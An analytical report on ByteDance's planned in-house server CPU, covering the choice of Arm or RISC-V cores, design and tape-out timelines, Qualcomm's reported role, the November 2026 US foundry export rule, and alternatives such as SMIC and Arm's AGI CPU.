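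Arm is the stronger choice for a chip that ByteDance wants to mass-produce in the second half of 2027. With a compute subsystem, the team of about 200 could concentrate on the parts that matter most to ByteDance's programs. ByteDance might have to accept slower cores than Amazon's or Google's, but many agents spend most of their time waiting, and it could compensate with more cores. ByteDance's engineers can also use Arm's AGI CPU to move software to Arm before their own chip is ready.

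RISC-V's benefits would mainly be long-term. ByteDance could keep improving its own core even if Arm raised its fees or a government stopped new licenses. It could also add instructions for tasks it runs constantly, though programs that used them would not work on other companies' chips. The savings on royalties are a minor benefit. Avoiding a royalty of $400 per chip would save $24 million on 60,000 chips, enough to pay 48 engineers for two years at the $250,000 a year assumed earlier, but a competitive core would probably need a larger team.

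Developing both an Arm and a RISC-V chip would protect ByteDance if one design failed or export rules suddenly changed, and the possibility of switching to RISC-V could help it negotiate with Arm. The two chips could share some parts, such as memory controllers, and much of the testing software. They would share less if ByteDance bought a complete compute subsystem from Arm, because Arm's license would then cover the connections between the cores as well as the cores themselves.

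The second design would still be expensive. If it added $150 million to the assumed $300 million and only one chip went into production, ByteDance would need 90,000 chips instead of 60,000 to break even. It would also have to divide its engineers between two projects when it is already short of time. A sensible compromise would be to finish the Arm chip first and keep a smaller team on RISC-V, testing it on internal programs that ByteDance can recompile and control.

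## Who would help design the chip, and how long would it take?

ByteDance could begin mass production in the second half of 2027, but only if it sends the design to a foundry by about January and the first chips work well. One serious fault would probably push volume production into 2028. Qualcomm, best known for smartphone chips, is the only partner a credible report has linked to the CPU. The evidence for its role is weaker than the evidence for the project. Several other reports about Qualcomm and ByteDance concern different chips.

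### From specification to volume production

Chip companies rarely publish how long each stage of a design takes. The durations below are rough estimates for a server CPU with ready-made cores.

| Stage | What happens | Rough duration |
|---|---|---:|
| Specification | Engineers decide what the chip must do | 3–6 months |
| Choice of cores | The company licenses a core design | 2–6 months |
| Logic design | Engineers describe the circuits in code | 9–15 months |
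| Verification | Engineers search the design for errors | 12–18 months |
| Physical layout | Engineers place the transistors and wires | 6–12 months |
| Tape-out and first samples | The foundry makes a small number of chips | 3–5 months |
| Testing and qualification | Engineers test the samples, then run them in servers | 6–9 months |
| Correction, if necessary | Engineers fix the design and order new samples | 5–9 months |
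| First volume production | The foundry makes chips in quantity | 3–4 months |

The stages before the tape-out overlap and would together take roughly 18 to 30 months. To tape out in January 2027, ByteDance would have had to start between July 2024 and July 2025, before the CPU price rises of 2026. This fits the claim by two of Reuters' sources that higher prices made ByteDance speed up an existing project.

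The specification sets the number of cores, the clock speed, the power limit and the amount of memory the chip can use. These choices are hard to change later. If ByteDance found halfway through the design that its agents needed more memory, the engineers might have to add memory controllers, enlarge the chip and find room for the extra wiring.

A company that licenses its cores can start logic design within months, while Alibaba spent two years on its C950 core alone. With licensed cores, most of the new code is for the parts around them, such as the network that carries data between cores and the connections to accelerators.

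Verification takes a lot of work because engineers can't edit a finished chip the way they edit software. They simulate the design and look for cases where it gives a wrong result, for example when two cores change the same piece of data at the same moment. Simulation is extremely slow. A simulator that ran 1,000 clock cycles a second would need about 35 days to reproduce one second of a 3-gigahertz chip's operation. Engineers therefore also use special machines that imitate the design much faster, so they can start Linux and test software before the chip exists.

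Physical layout turns the code into the positions of billions of transistors and the wires between them. At 3 gigahertz, a signal has a third of a nanosecond to get from one stage of a circuit to the next, so engineers keep moving parts and rerouting wires until every signal arrives in time. The layout suits only one foundry's process, so if ByteDance had to change foundries, it would need to repeat most of this stage, which could take another 6 to 12 months.

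After tape-out, the foundry makes masks that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip and uses them to build the layers on silicon wafers. When the first packaged samples arrive, engineers start an operating system on them and measure their speed and power use. ByteDance would then run the chips in servers for months, first with test programs and later with a small share of real traffic.

ByteDance has an advantage over companies that sell CPUs at this point, because its chip would need to work only with its own machines and programs rather than those of many customers. ByteDance could get around a minor fault by changing its software or turning off a feature.

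### The cost of a failed first tape-out

A fault that software can't work around would probably delay the chip by five to nine months: one or two to find the cause and correct the design, three to five to make new samples, and one or two to test them. The delay is shorter if the fault is only in the wiring. Foundries build the transistors first and the wiring on top, so a customer can ask the foundry to hold back some half-finished wafers and add corrected wiring to those.

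A chip that works but is too slow can be harder to fix, because the engineers may have to change the logic and repeat much of the verification and layout. ByteDance's 2026 accelerator seems to have had this problem.

### Could mass production start in 2027?

The stages after the tape-out take 12 to 18 months in total without a correction and 17 to 27 months with one. 鲍 quotes an estimate of 18 to 24 months from industry analysts, which may therefore allow for one correction. If ByteDance taped out in January 2027 and needed no correction, its first volume chips would arrive between January and July 2028, after the target.

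ByteDance could save time by ordering volume production before it finished testing. If it placed the order two months after the first samples arrived, the first volume chips would be ready 8 to 11 months after the tape-out, between September and December 2027. Testing in servers would finish between October 2027 and March 2028, so ByteDance could have the chips by the end of 2027 but not yet trust them with much of its traffic.

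An even bolder method is to start large-scale production as soon as TSMC finishes the masks, before any samples come back. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said at its investor day in June that the company sometimes does this (Qualcomm, 2026). It would be riskier for ByteDance, which has much less experience with its own CPUs than Qualcomm has with phone chips. If ByteDance ordered 20,000 chips early and a fault made them useless, it would lose $60 million at the unit cost assumed earlier.

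Amazon, Microsoft and Arm usually announce a server CPU when most of this work is over, so it is hard to tell from their launch dates how long it took. Qualcomm offers a better comparison, although its chip is an accelerator. On its earnings call of 29 July 2026, Qualcomm (2026) said it had taped out HBC Gen 1, which puts computing circuits directly under a stack of memory. It planned to launch the first product in mid-2027, about 11 months later if the tape-out was in July. At that pace, a ByteDance CPU taped out in January 2027 would launch in December, just within the company's target. But Qualcomm's launch date is also only a plan, and a chip can launch before it is available in large volumes.

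Qualcomm also said on the call that wafer production had begun for two custom chips, and that it expected the first revenue from them between October and December. This roughly supports the estimate of three or four months for the first volume chips.

If Chen's sources used "mass production" to mean that the foundry would start work on a volume order, ByteDance could reach that point between June and August 2027. But they also spoke of wider deployment in the same half-year, which would require finished and tested chips.

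To meet the whole target, ByteDance would need five things to happen: it tapes out by January, the first samples have no serious faults, they are fast enough to be worth installing, the server tests go quickly, and the foundry and other suppliers deliver on time. If each had an independent 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

An earlier tape-out, which one of Chen's sources thought possible, would help most. A tape-out in September 2026 would have left ByteDance 15 months until the end of 2027, a reasonable period for a chip that needs no correction. But nobody seems to have reported a tape-out that month.

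AI tools may shorten the design stages. In September, Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would use Amazon's AI services more in chip design to shorten its design cycles, but did not say by how much. Such tools can do much less to shorten the months that wafers spend in a foundry.

### What does a design partner do?

A design partner can take over the stages where experience matters most. ByteDance's engineers could decide what the chip should do and design the parts specific to the company's programs. The partner could supply other parts it has already tested, do the physical layout and deal with the foundry. The circuits that move data in and out of the chip at high speed are especially useful to buy, because they are difficult to design and have to suit a particular manufacturing process.

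Qualcomm bought Alphawave Semi, a specialist in such circuits, for about $2.4 billion in 2025, according to *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026). Qualcomm also has far more manufacturing experience than ByteDance. Amon told investors that Qualcomm tapes out over 75 chips a year and uses more than a million wafers a year on the newest processes.

ByteDance has looked for help designing chips before. Fortune (2024) reported in June that the American company Broadcom already supplied it with a 7-nanometer AI processor. The two companies had discussed a 5-nanometer processor designed for ByteDance but had not reached a deal.

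Foundry capacity may be the most valuable thing a partner can offer. According to TrendForce's summary of Chen's article, Qualcomm could help ByteDance with shortages in wafer production and advanced packaging. But Qualcomm has shortages too, and said in July that supply constraints would reduce its share of the modem chips in Apple's next iPhones. Weak phone sales may free some of its capacity, but its new data-center customers will want it too.

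ByteDance would have to pay for Qualcomm's help. Qualcomm expects its gross margin to return to 48–50%, according to CNA's *Qualcomm shares slide as smartphone weakness clouds growth push*. If ByteDance bought its own CPU through Qualcomm at a 48% margin, a chip that cost $3,000 to make would cost ByteDance about $5,770. Under the earlier assumptions of an $8,000 purchase price and a $300 million design cost, ByteDance would break even after about 134,500 chips instead of 60,000. Qualcomm might accept a lower margin on a chip that ByteDance had partly designed. At a 30% margin, ByteDance would break even after about 80,800 chips.

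### Which ByteDance chips is Qualcomm working on?

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that ByteDance would buy millions of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) from Qualcomm to support its agent software. These are AI chips, not CPUs. A separate source told Bloomberg that Qualcomm would also help manufacture a chip ByteDance had already designed itself, according to Quartz (2026). Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately responded to its questions (*Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*).

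The finished design was almost certainly not the new CPU, since ByteDance was reportedly still choosing between Arm and RISC-V two days later. The Next Web also treated the finished design and the new CPU as separate projects.

On 24 June, Reuters reported more tentatively, citing four people, that Qualcomm was in talks to provide design services to ByteDance. If the talks succeeded, ByteDance would become an early customer of that business, according to the Reuters text in The Standard's *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip design services to ByteDance*. Three of the people stressed that the outcome was uncertain, Constantin reports. One said the talks involved video processing units, with mass production planned by the end of 2026.

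The May and June reports are compatible if ByteDance had agreed to buy Qualcomm's AI chips but was still negotiating over design work. They are harder to reconcile if Qualcomm's help with ByteDance's own design was already part of the deal, as Bloomberg's source said. The completed design that Bloomberg mentioned may be the video processor, which would have had to be nearly finished in June to reach mass production by December.

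Five days after the Reuters report, Chen's article said that ByteDance was collaborating with Qualcomm to speed up the CPU's development and help secure foundry capacity. 鲍 attributes this claim to two people. In its summary, TrendForce describes the companies only as "in discussions". Nobody else seems to have independently confirmed that Qualcomm is working on the CPU, and there is no report of a signed contract for it.

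Chen's account is still plausible. Reuters' sources said in May that ByteDance was seeking help with design and foundry capacity. Qualcomm can offer both, and it was already negotiating with ByteDance over other chips.

Qualcomm's later statements don't settle the matter. In July, its finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, described the customers for the two custom chips only as "global scale hyperscalers". 鲍 had reported in June that ByteDance was thought to be one of them, which is possible, especially if one of the chips is the video processor, which was due at about the same time. But Qualcomm's data-center customers also include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to CNA. Neither chip is likely to be ByteDance's new CPU, because wafer production for both had begun by July, when the CPU's design was apparently unfinished.

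The latest report linking the two companies seems to be from October, when Asianet Newsable repeated that ByteDance had agreed to buy Qualcomm's AI chips. The report did not mention the CPU.

### Qualcomm's own server CPU

Qualcomm is also developing the Dragonfly C1000, a server CPU to sell under its own name. The chip will have more than 250 Arm-based cores running at over 5 gigahertz, spread across several chiplets. Qualcomm claims, according to ServerNews' *Qualcomm представила 250-ядерный серверный Arm-процессор Dragonfly C1000*, that it will do twice as much work per watt as existing server CPUs, but outsiders can't test this until they have the chip.

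Qualcomm released a 48-core server CPU, the Centriq 2400, in 2017 and canceled the project in 2019, according to ServerNews. The C1000 is therefore not its first server CPU, despite the title of Mujtaba (2026), *Qualcomm Claims Single-Core Leadership for Its First Server CPU, the Dragonfly C1000*. Qualcomm knows how to design a server CPU but has not shown that it can stay in the business.

Qualcomm and Meta announced that Meta plans to use the C1000 in its next generation of servers, and that production will start in the second half of 2028. That is a year after ByteDance hopes to mass-produce its own CPU. Even with its own cores and long experience of tape-outs, Qualcomm has allowed itself at least two years from the announcement to production. This makes ByteDance's date look ambitious, though the comparison is inexact because the C1000's tape-out date isn't public and ByteDance may want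 a simpler chip.

Qualcomm also has mixed incentives because of its own CPU, the C1000. If Qualcomm helps ByteDance build a CPU, it may lose a possible C1000 customer. But ByteDance might never buy the C1000, and Qualcomm would at least earn something from the custom chip.

### Why would Qualcomm want the work?

Qualcomm needs business outside smartphones, which brought in about two-thirds of its product revenue in the quarter to March 2026, according to *Qualcomm unveils AI data center CPU, names Meta as first major customer* (Avcioglu, 2026). In the quarter to September, its handset revenue fell 26% to $5.14 billion, CNA reports, and its forecast for the following quarter includes no further sales to Apple. Qualcomm wants data-center revenue to reach $5 billion in its 2027 financial year and $15 billion in 2029. It expects $1 billion of the 2027 total to come from custom chips, TrendForce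 reports.

China is already Qualcomm's largest market. It supplied 46% of the company's revenue in 2025, 鲍 writes, or $20.3 billion according to yogesh002's investor blog. Even if ByteDance accounted for the entire $1 billion from custom chips, that would be only about 5% of Qualcomm's Chinese revenue. Phone makers such as Xiaomi matter far more. Although Qualcomm has good reason to want ByteDance as a customer, it has little reason to risk breaking US export rules or losing its phone business in China over one CPU.

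## Can a foundry still make the chip under the US rules of November 2026?

TSMC and Samsung probably can't make ByteDance's CPU on a modern process without a US license. Since 19 November 2026, foundries have had to presume that an advanced chip from a designer with a Chinese parent company is an AI chip for data centers. This presumption covers even a CPU with a small fraction of an AI chip's computing power. ByteDance might avoid the presumption if Qualcomm designed the chip. ByteDance could also turn to the Chinese foundry SMIC, but the CPU would probably be weaker and arrive in 2028.

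The new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. BIS says the rule is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting around existing controls by using data centers in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists three ways a Chinese company could previously obtain advanced computing power: renting chips abroad, diverting them through another country, or designing its own and having a foreign foundry make them. The measures against foreign manufacture are a smaller part of the rule, but they are the ones that affect ByteDance's CPU.

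### What a foundry has to check

US law applies to factories in Taiwan and South Korea because they use American technology. BIS controls certain foreign-made chips if they were made with American technology, software or tools, and it considers advanced chips almost impossible to make without them.

A foundry that received a CPU design from ByteDance would now go through these steps:

1. Check the process. The presumption applies to logic chips, which compute rather than store data, at the 16/14-nanometer node or below. It also applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that foundries use on newer nodes.
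2. Find out who designed the chip, where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.
3. Check whether the designer is on the US government's list of approved designers or temporarily counts as "authorized". If so, the chip can escape the presumption.
4. If the designer is neither and has a Chinese parent, treat the chip as a controlled AI chip for data centers.
5. Obtain a license before shipping it.

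The license requirement applies wherever the chip is going, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so ByteDance can't avoid it by taking delivery at a data center outside China. A design subsidiary in another country would not help either, because the foundry must also consider where the parent company is headquartered.

### What changed from the January 2025 rule

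BIS introduced the presumption nearly two years earlier, in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). At the time, a foundry could overcome it with several kinds of evidence, two of which were available to Chinese designers.

| Evidence that the chip is not a controlled AI chip | January 2025 | November 2026, if the designer has a Chinese parent |
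|---|---|---|
| The designer is approved or authorized | Accepted, but Chinese companies can't qualify | Same |
| The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms a low transistor count | Accepted | Not accepted |
| An approved packaging company confirms a low transistor count | Accepted | Not accepted |

A "low" count meant fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that most AI accelerators need, BIS planned to raise the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

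The Financial Times described the lost route as confirmation by independent packaging companies that a design was outside the controls, while Reuters described it as checks by TSMC itself. Both descriptions fit the January 2025 rule.

The effect on small chips is less clear. The new text still uses transistor-count criteria in defining the presumption, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). But BIS no longer lets designers with Chinese parent companies overcome the presumption unless they are approved or authorized. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* takes this to mean that having fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM is no longer enough to clear a chip. The foundries seem to agree, since they have also paused shipments of phone processors, which are much smaller than large server chips.

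### How far is a CPU from the AI chip limit?

The US measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers**

The factor of two counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it uses them.

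The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a chip below that threshold is exempt from the worldwide license requirement if it is not designed or marketed for data centers. ByteDance's CPU is for data centers, so it doesn't qualify. Since October 2023, the controls have also covered some data-center chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more, if they have a lot of computing power for their area.

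A large CPU is well below both figures. Suppose it has 136 cores, as many as Arm's AGI CPU, running at 3.7 gigahertz. Each core has two 128-bit vector units, which do arithmetic on several numbers at once. Each unit holds 16 eight-bit numbers, and if it uses each number twice in a small matrix calculation, it does 32 multiply-adds per cycle.

136 cores × 2 units × 32 multiply-adds × 3.7 billion cycles per second = 32.2 trillion multiply-adds per second

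TPP = 2 × 32.2 × 8 = 515

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, about 31 times as much, and its B300 has 54,000. With 256 such cores, the CPU would reach only about 970, and it would need nearly 1,270 cores to reach 4,800.

The estimate depends on the vector units. Some CPUs have larger circuits for AI arithmetic. If ByteDance added enough of these to do ten times as many multiply-adds per cycle, the 136-core chip would have a TPP of about 5,150 and be a controlled chip in its own right. ByteDance would have little reason to add them if the CPU is meant to work beside accelerators.

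So the presumption would apply to ByteDance's CPU even though the chip's actual performance would not make it restricted. ByteDance could calculate a TPP of 515 and show the foundry the calculation, but the foundry could not rely on it because ByteDance is not an approved designer. AMD, which is approved, can have a CPU of the same size made on the same production line.

### Would the old rule have let the CPU through?

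A large CPU would have had trouble under the rules even before November. Arm's AGI CPU has around 100 billion transistors, about 50 billion in each half, which is more than three times the January 2025 limit of 30 billion. At the same number of transistors per core, 30 billion would be enough for about 41 cores, and 35 billion for about 48. Smaller cores would allow a somewhat higher count.

BIS estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter, then adding up the dies in the package. On a process that fits 100 million per square millimeter, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimeters. A designer therefore can't lower the count by leaving part of a die sparsely filled or by splitting a large CPU into chiplets.

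The November rule therefore matters most for a CPU of modest size. If ByteDance was planning something as large as the AGI CPU, it already needed a license or an approved or authorized designer, and it must have known this when it began looking for partners. This may also explain its interest in Qualcomm, along with the need for design help and foundry capacity.

ByteDance has reportedly used an early version of the CPU since late 2025. Under the old limit, TSMC or Samsung could have delivered it in 2025 on an advanced process without a license only if the chip was fairly small or had a qualifying outside designer. SMIC could also have made it.

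### Why does the US use a presumption?

BIS chose the process node and transistor count because a foundry can check them. Computing power is harder to verify. BIS found that contracts could prevent foundries from examining a customer's design files, and that performance was difficult to judge from those files anyway. A customer could also order a chip just below the limit and have another company combine it with others in one package.

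An earlier warning sign had applied only to products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS concluded that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance threshold. It also reported persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

Companies with a Chinese parent can't join the approved list because BIS thinks they may come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. The wider aim is to keep China from using advanced AI to improve its weapons and military planning. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the November rule.

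These reasons are stronger for accelerators than for CPUs. A server CPU with a TPP of around 500 would be a poor substitute for an Nvidia chip, however many ByteDance bought. But a foundry that accepted ByteDance's description of its chip would again be relying on the customer's word, which is what BIS wants to prevent. BIS could have made an exception for chips that an independent laboratory had tested, but the laboratory would have needed samples, which the foundry would have had to make first.

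### What have TSMC and Samsung done?

TSMC has ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometers and below unless customers have US export licenses, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. It will generally offer Chinese designers its 28- and 40-nanometer processes instead, provided their chips don't use HBM or need advanced packaging (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, 2026).

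TSMC will also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging suppliers and shipping routes. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the US, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the rule where it applied.

Samsung has paused some shipments too. The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers that deliveries would stop while the foundries applied for licenses, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The report named ByteDance as a Samsung customer but did not establish that Samsung had stopped any of ByteDance's orders. 世界新聞網's *傳美出口管制新規衝擊 台積電、三星暫停部分對中晶片出貨*, a fuller account of the same report, adds that Samsung declined to comment.

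These pauses show that the two most obvious candidates are applying the rule strictly, but not that the project has stopped, since nobody has reported which foundry ByteDance chose for the CPU. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process until 19 November, so the rule seems to have cut off access that companies were using.

### Would the US grant a license?

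An industry insider told the Financial Times that the US would probably approve licenses for ordinary phone chips, although the process could cause long production delays. Like those chips, ByteDance's CPU has little computing power of the kind the US controls, but it is a harder case because it is meant for the data centers of one of China's largest AI companies.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed US policy for some AI chips. Officials now consider license applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the chips are already on sale in the United States. ByteDance's CPU would easily meet the performance limit, since the H200 has the same TPP as the H100. But ByteDance wants the CPU for its own use and has no plans to sell it in the US, so the policy probably wouldn't cover it.

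ByteDance's best argument for a license would be that it can already buy comparable CPUs. The US allows Arm to sell it the AGI CPU, so refusing a license for a similar chip would hardly reduce ByteDance's computing power. But the same fact can support a refusal. If ByteDance can buy what it needs from Intel, AMD or Arm, the US loses little by refusing and avoids helping a Chinese company learn to design advanced processors. Export controls already make the same distinction between finished chips and designs for Arm's fastest cores.

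The US could therefore grant or refuse a license, and even an approval might come too late for ByteDance's schedule. With a tape-out in January 2027 and an early production order, a three-month wait for the license would still delay the first volume chips to between December 2027 and March 2028. The foundry would also need permission to ship the first test samples, so ByteDance couldn't use the wait to test them. A foundry could make the wafers and hold them until the license was granted, but TSMC's decision to halt orders suggests it is unwilling to.

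### Could Qualcomm act as the designer?

Qualcomm was one of the 33 companies on the original approved list in January 2025, along with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Marvell and Taiwan's MediaTek. There seems to be no report that BIS has removed it. Qualcomm is also reportedly helping ByteDance with the CPU, so it is the obvious company to tell a foundry that the chip's TPP is below the limit.

Whether the foundry could accept this depends on who designed the chip. If Qualcomm sold ByteDance a version of its own server CPU, Qualcomm would clearly be the designer. It would probably also count as the designer of a CPU it made to ByteDance's specifications. Qualcomm is much less likely to be able to vouch for a chip if ByteDance's engineers designed the main circuits and Qualcomm only arranged the physical layout and placed the order. BIS limited the approved list to companies with real experience or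 credible plans in chip design because other companies can't vouch for chips they didn't work on. A foundry would have good reason to apply the same principle to each order, and TSMC's new checks on intermediaries target this kind of arrangement.

If Qualcomm did qualify, ByteDance being the customer should not matter for a CPU. The restriction on chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese parent applies only to chips in the controlled class, and a CPU with a TPP of 515 would leave that class once an approved designer had attested to its performance. For chips still in the class, BIS interprets "for an entity" very broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it includes cases where the Chinese company is only an indirect buyer. An accelerator from Qualcomm would still need a license if it exceeded the limits.

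Qualcomm would be risking its place on the approved list for a fairly small order. BIS can suspend or revoke that place, which Qualcomm needs for its own phone and data-center chips. Qualcomm would therefore have strong reason to insist on doing enough of the design to satisfy a foundry's lawyers. ByteDance would then get its CPU but have less control over the design, and it might have to discard work its team had already finished.

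A less well-known design company in Taiwan or another eligible country could offer similar help as an authorized designer, but perhaps not for long enough. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for these companies to apply for full approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, after which applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. A company that applied on the last day would keep this status until about 29 June 2027. Unless BIS had approved it by then, it could not help ByteDance with volume production in the second half of 2027.

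### Could SMIC make the CPU?

ByteDance could use SMIC, China's largest foundry, without relying on TSMC or Samsung to obtain a license. The research firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometer SMIC processor in a Huawei phone in 2023, so SMIC can make a modern server CPU of some kind, though it would be less efficient than one made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. SMIC can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print its finest patterns, so it has to form small features in several steps with older machines, which takes longer and creates more opportunities for defects.

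SMIC does not publish its yield on this process. The effect of yield is still easy to estimate, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A simple formula gives the share of good dies:

**share of good dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)**

Suppose ByteDance wants 60,000 CPUs, as in the earlier break-even example, and each CPU needs 600 square millimeters of silicon, as one die or four chiplets.

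| Defects per square centimeter | Silicon in each CPU | Share of good dies | Wafers needed |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | One 600 mm² die | 55% | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | Four 150 mm² dies | 86% | 670 |
| 0.5 | One 600 mm² die | 5% | 13,300 |
| 0.5 | Four 150 mm² dies | 47% | 1,200 |

The defect rates are illustrative, not estimates for SMIC. The formula assumes that every defect ruins a die, but a CPU with spare cores can tolerate many defects. With chiplets, ByteDance could use a fairly poor manufacturing process. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer and the higher defect rate, the silicon for each CPU would cost about $200 with four chiplets and about $2,200 with a single large die.

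Capacity is probably a bigger obstacle than yield. Asianet Newsable's account of the Financial Times report mentions capacity constraints at SMIC, and Chinese companies also need its most advanced lines for AI accelerators. ByteDance can still buy CPUs from Intel and AMD, but its access to foreign accelerators is much more restricted, so it would probably gain more from using advanced SMIC wafers for accelerators than for CPUs.

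If ByteDance has laid out the chip for TSMC or Samsung, changing foundries would also add 6 to 12 months. If it started the change in December 2026, it could tape out at SMIC between June and December 2027. With an early production order, the first volume chips would follow between February and November 2028. The delay would be shorter if ByteDance had already prepared a SMIC version, but no one has reported this.

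Using SMIC also carries some legal risk. SMIC uses American equipment too, so by BIS's reasoning its advanced chips may be subject to the same controls. The US can't easily stop a delivery inside China, but it could punish a customer with large businesses abroad, and ByteDance has more to lose abroad than most Chinese chip designers.

### Would an older process be good enough?

The 28-nanometer process that TSMC still offers would avoid the presumption, but it is a poor choice for a new server CPU. It fits very roughly 15 million transistors into a square millimeter, so a die of 800 square millimeters, close to the largest that standard equipment can print in one piece, would hold about 12 billion. At the same ratio of transistors to cores as Arm's AGI CPU, that is enough for 16 cores.

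ByteDance could use smaller cores or put several dies in a package, though TSMC's ban on advanced packaging for these customers limits how closely ByteDance could connect the dies. The cores would also run more slowly and use more electricity for the same work, so ByteDance would need many more servers. An older process might suit a small chip that manages a server, but such a chip would not replace the CPUs ByteDance buys from Intel and AMD.

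### The chip industry's objections

Much of the criticism concerns chips unrelated to data centers. The 16- and 14-nanometer nodes are about ten years old, and companies use them for televisions, cars and phones. Tom's Hardware reports that a source told Nikkei Asia the rule would delay shipments to chip developers worldwide and hurt young companies in many Asian countries. TSMC had reportedly also paused some shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checked whether they complied.

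Companies in friendly countries can run into the same problem. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli designers can't count as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The firm also expects a significant new compliance burden for designers, foundries and packaging companies. The US chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), sent BIS comments and questions about the foundry checks in the January 2025 rule, but it does not seem to have published a response to the new rule.

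These objections give BIS a reason to make approvals faster or exempt phone and car chips. Such changes would do little for ByteDance, whose CPU is for data centers. ByteDance would benefit more if BIS accepted independent evidence of a chip's TPP, or excluded CPUs below a certain TPP from the presumption. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, about when ByteDance had hoped to finish its design. BIS has no deadline for changing the rule after that, so ByteDance may have to choose a foundry before it knows whether the rule will change.

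## What else can ByteDance use, and how dependent would it remain?

ByteDance can keep running its agents on Intel and AMD CPUs, and it has also agreed to use Arm's finished server chip, the AGI CPU. It could also use Chinese CPUs, but they are weaker and probably rely on the same scarce factories that ByteDance's own chip might need. A successful in-house CPU would reduce ByteDance's purchases from Intel and AMD, but the company would still depend on American technology, and the CPU could not replace the accelerators that ByteDance is struggling to obtain.

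### Volcano Engine and the AGI CPU

Arm named ByteDance as an AGI CPU customer on 2 June 2026, Cherney reports, five days after Reuters revealed the in-house project. More details came on 8 September, at an Arm event in Shanghai. Volcano Engine is building its next cloud services on the chip and will use it to run sandboxes for agents. Li Yueyuan, who leads Volcano Engine's product managers for basic cloud services, said an early evaluation had shown good potential in mainstream cloud work, according to 彭 (2026), in *云计算战场，x86阵营失守？*

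Reports differ on whether customers could already use the sandboxes. 财新网's *ARM的自研AI CPU获联想、字节跳动两大中国客户 智能体时代CPU格局如何变化？* (2026) says they were on the market, while TechNode's *ByteDance’s Volcano Engine to bring Arm AGI CPU-powered agentic sandboxes to market* (2026) describes only a plan. Awad's announcement, *Arm expands AI infrastructure for the agentic era*, says Volcano Engine is "bringing" them to market, which could mean either. Arm would not give 财新网 a timetable or details of the deal.

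Any service that existed in September was probably small. Arm had delivered initial chips to several customers by July, but it expects the first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027, according to IT之家's *Arm 2027 财年第二财季营收 14.4 亿美元同比增长 27% 创 Q2 历史新高* (2026). Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, said shipments in the last quarter of 2026 would be minimal, if any (Zacks' *Arm Holdings' Q2 Earnings Call Centers on AGI CPU Expansion* (2026)). Volcano Engine could run a trial on early chips but not move most of its sandboxes to them.

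Arm expects to sell $2 billion worth of AGI CPUs by March 2028 and has secured the supplies to make them, according to The Business Times' *Arm’s third-quarter revenue forecast above estimates but investors unimpressed* (2026). At an assumed $8,000 each, that is 250,000 chips. Meta is the main customer, and OpenAI, Oracle and Cloudflare are also developing products around the chip. If ByteDance received a tenth of them, it would have 25,000 chips with 3.4 million cores, enough for more than five million agents under the earlier starting assumptions. Even a modest share could therefore cover a large part of ByteDance's sandboxes.

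### Do the November rules affect delivery?

TSMC makes Arm's AGI CPU on a 3-nanometer process, so the US presumption about advanced chips also applies to it. Unlike ByteDance, Arm can qualify to overcome that presumption. According to Holland & Knight, a company can be an authorized designer only if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that belongs to one of two groups. Britain, where Arm is headquartered, is in both groups, as is Japan, where Arm's majority owner, SoftBank, is based.

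It is not publicly clear whether Arm is already an approved or authorized designer. If it were neither, TSMC would need a license to ship the chip to any customer, including Meta, so Arm has a strong reason to settle its status quickly. Temporary authorization could cover the first deliveries to ByteDance, but it would expire around the end of June 2027 unless BIS approved Arm by then.

Delivery could still be late. Arm gave its schedule on 4 November, before the US government released the rule. TSMC has since reportedly held back some non-Chinese designers' chips while it checks them. Cherney reports that Arm also works with Socionext, a Japanese design company that can obtain wafers and packaging. TSMC now examines intermediaries more closely, so it may also want to check Socionext's role.

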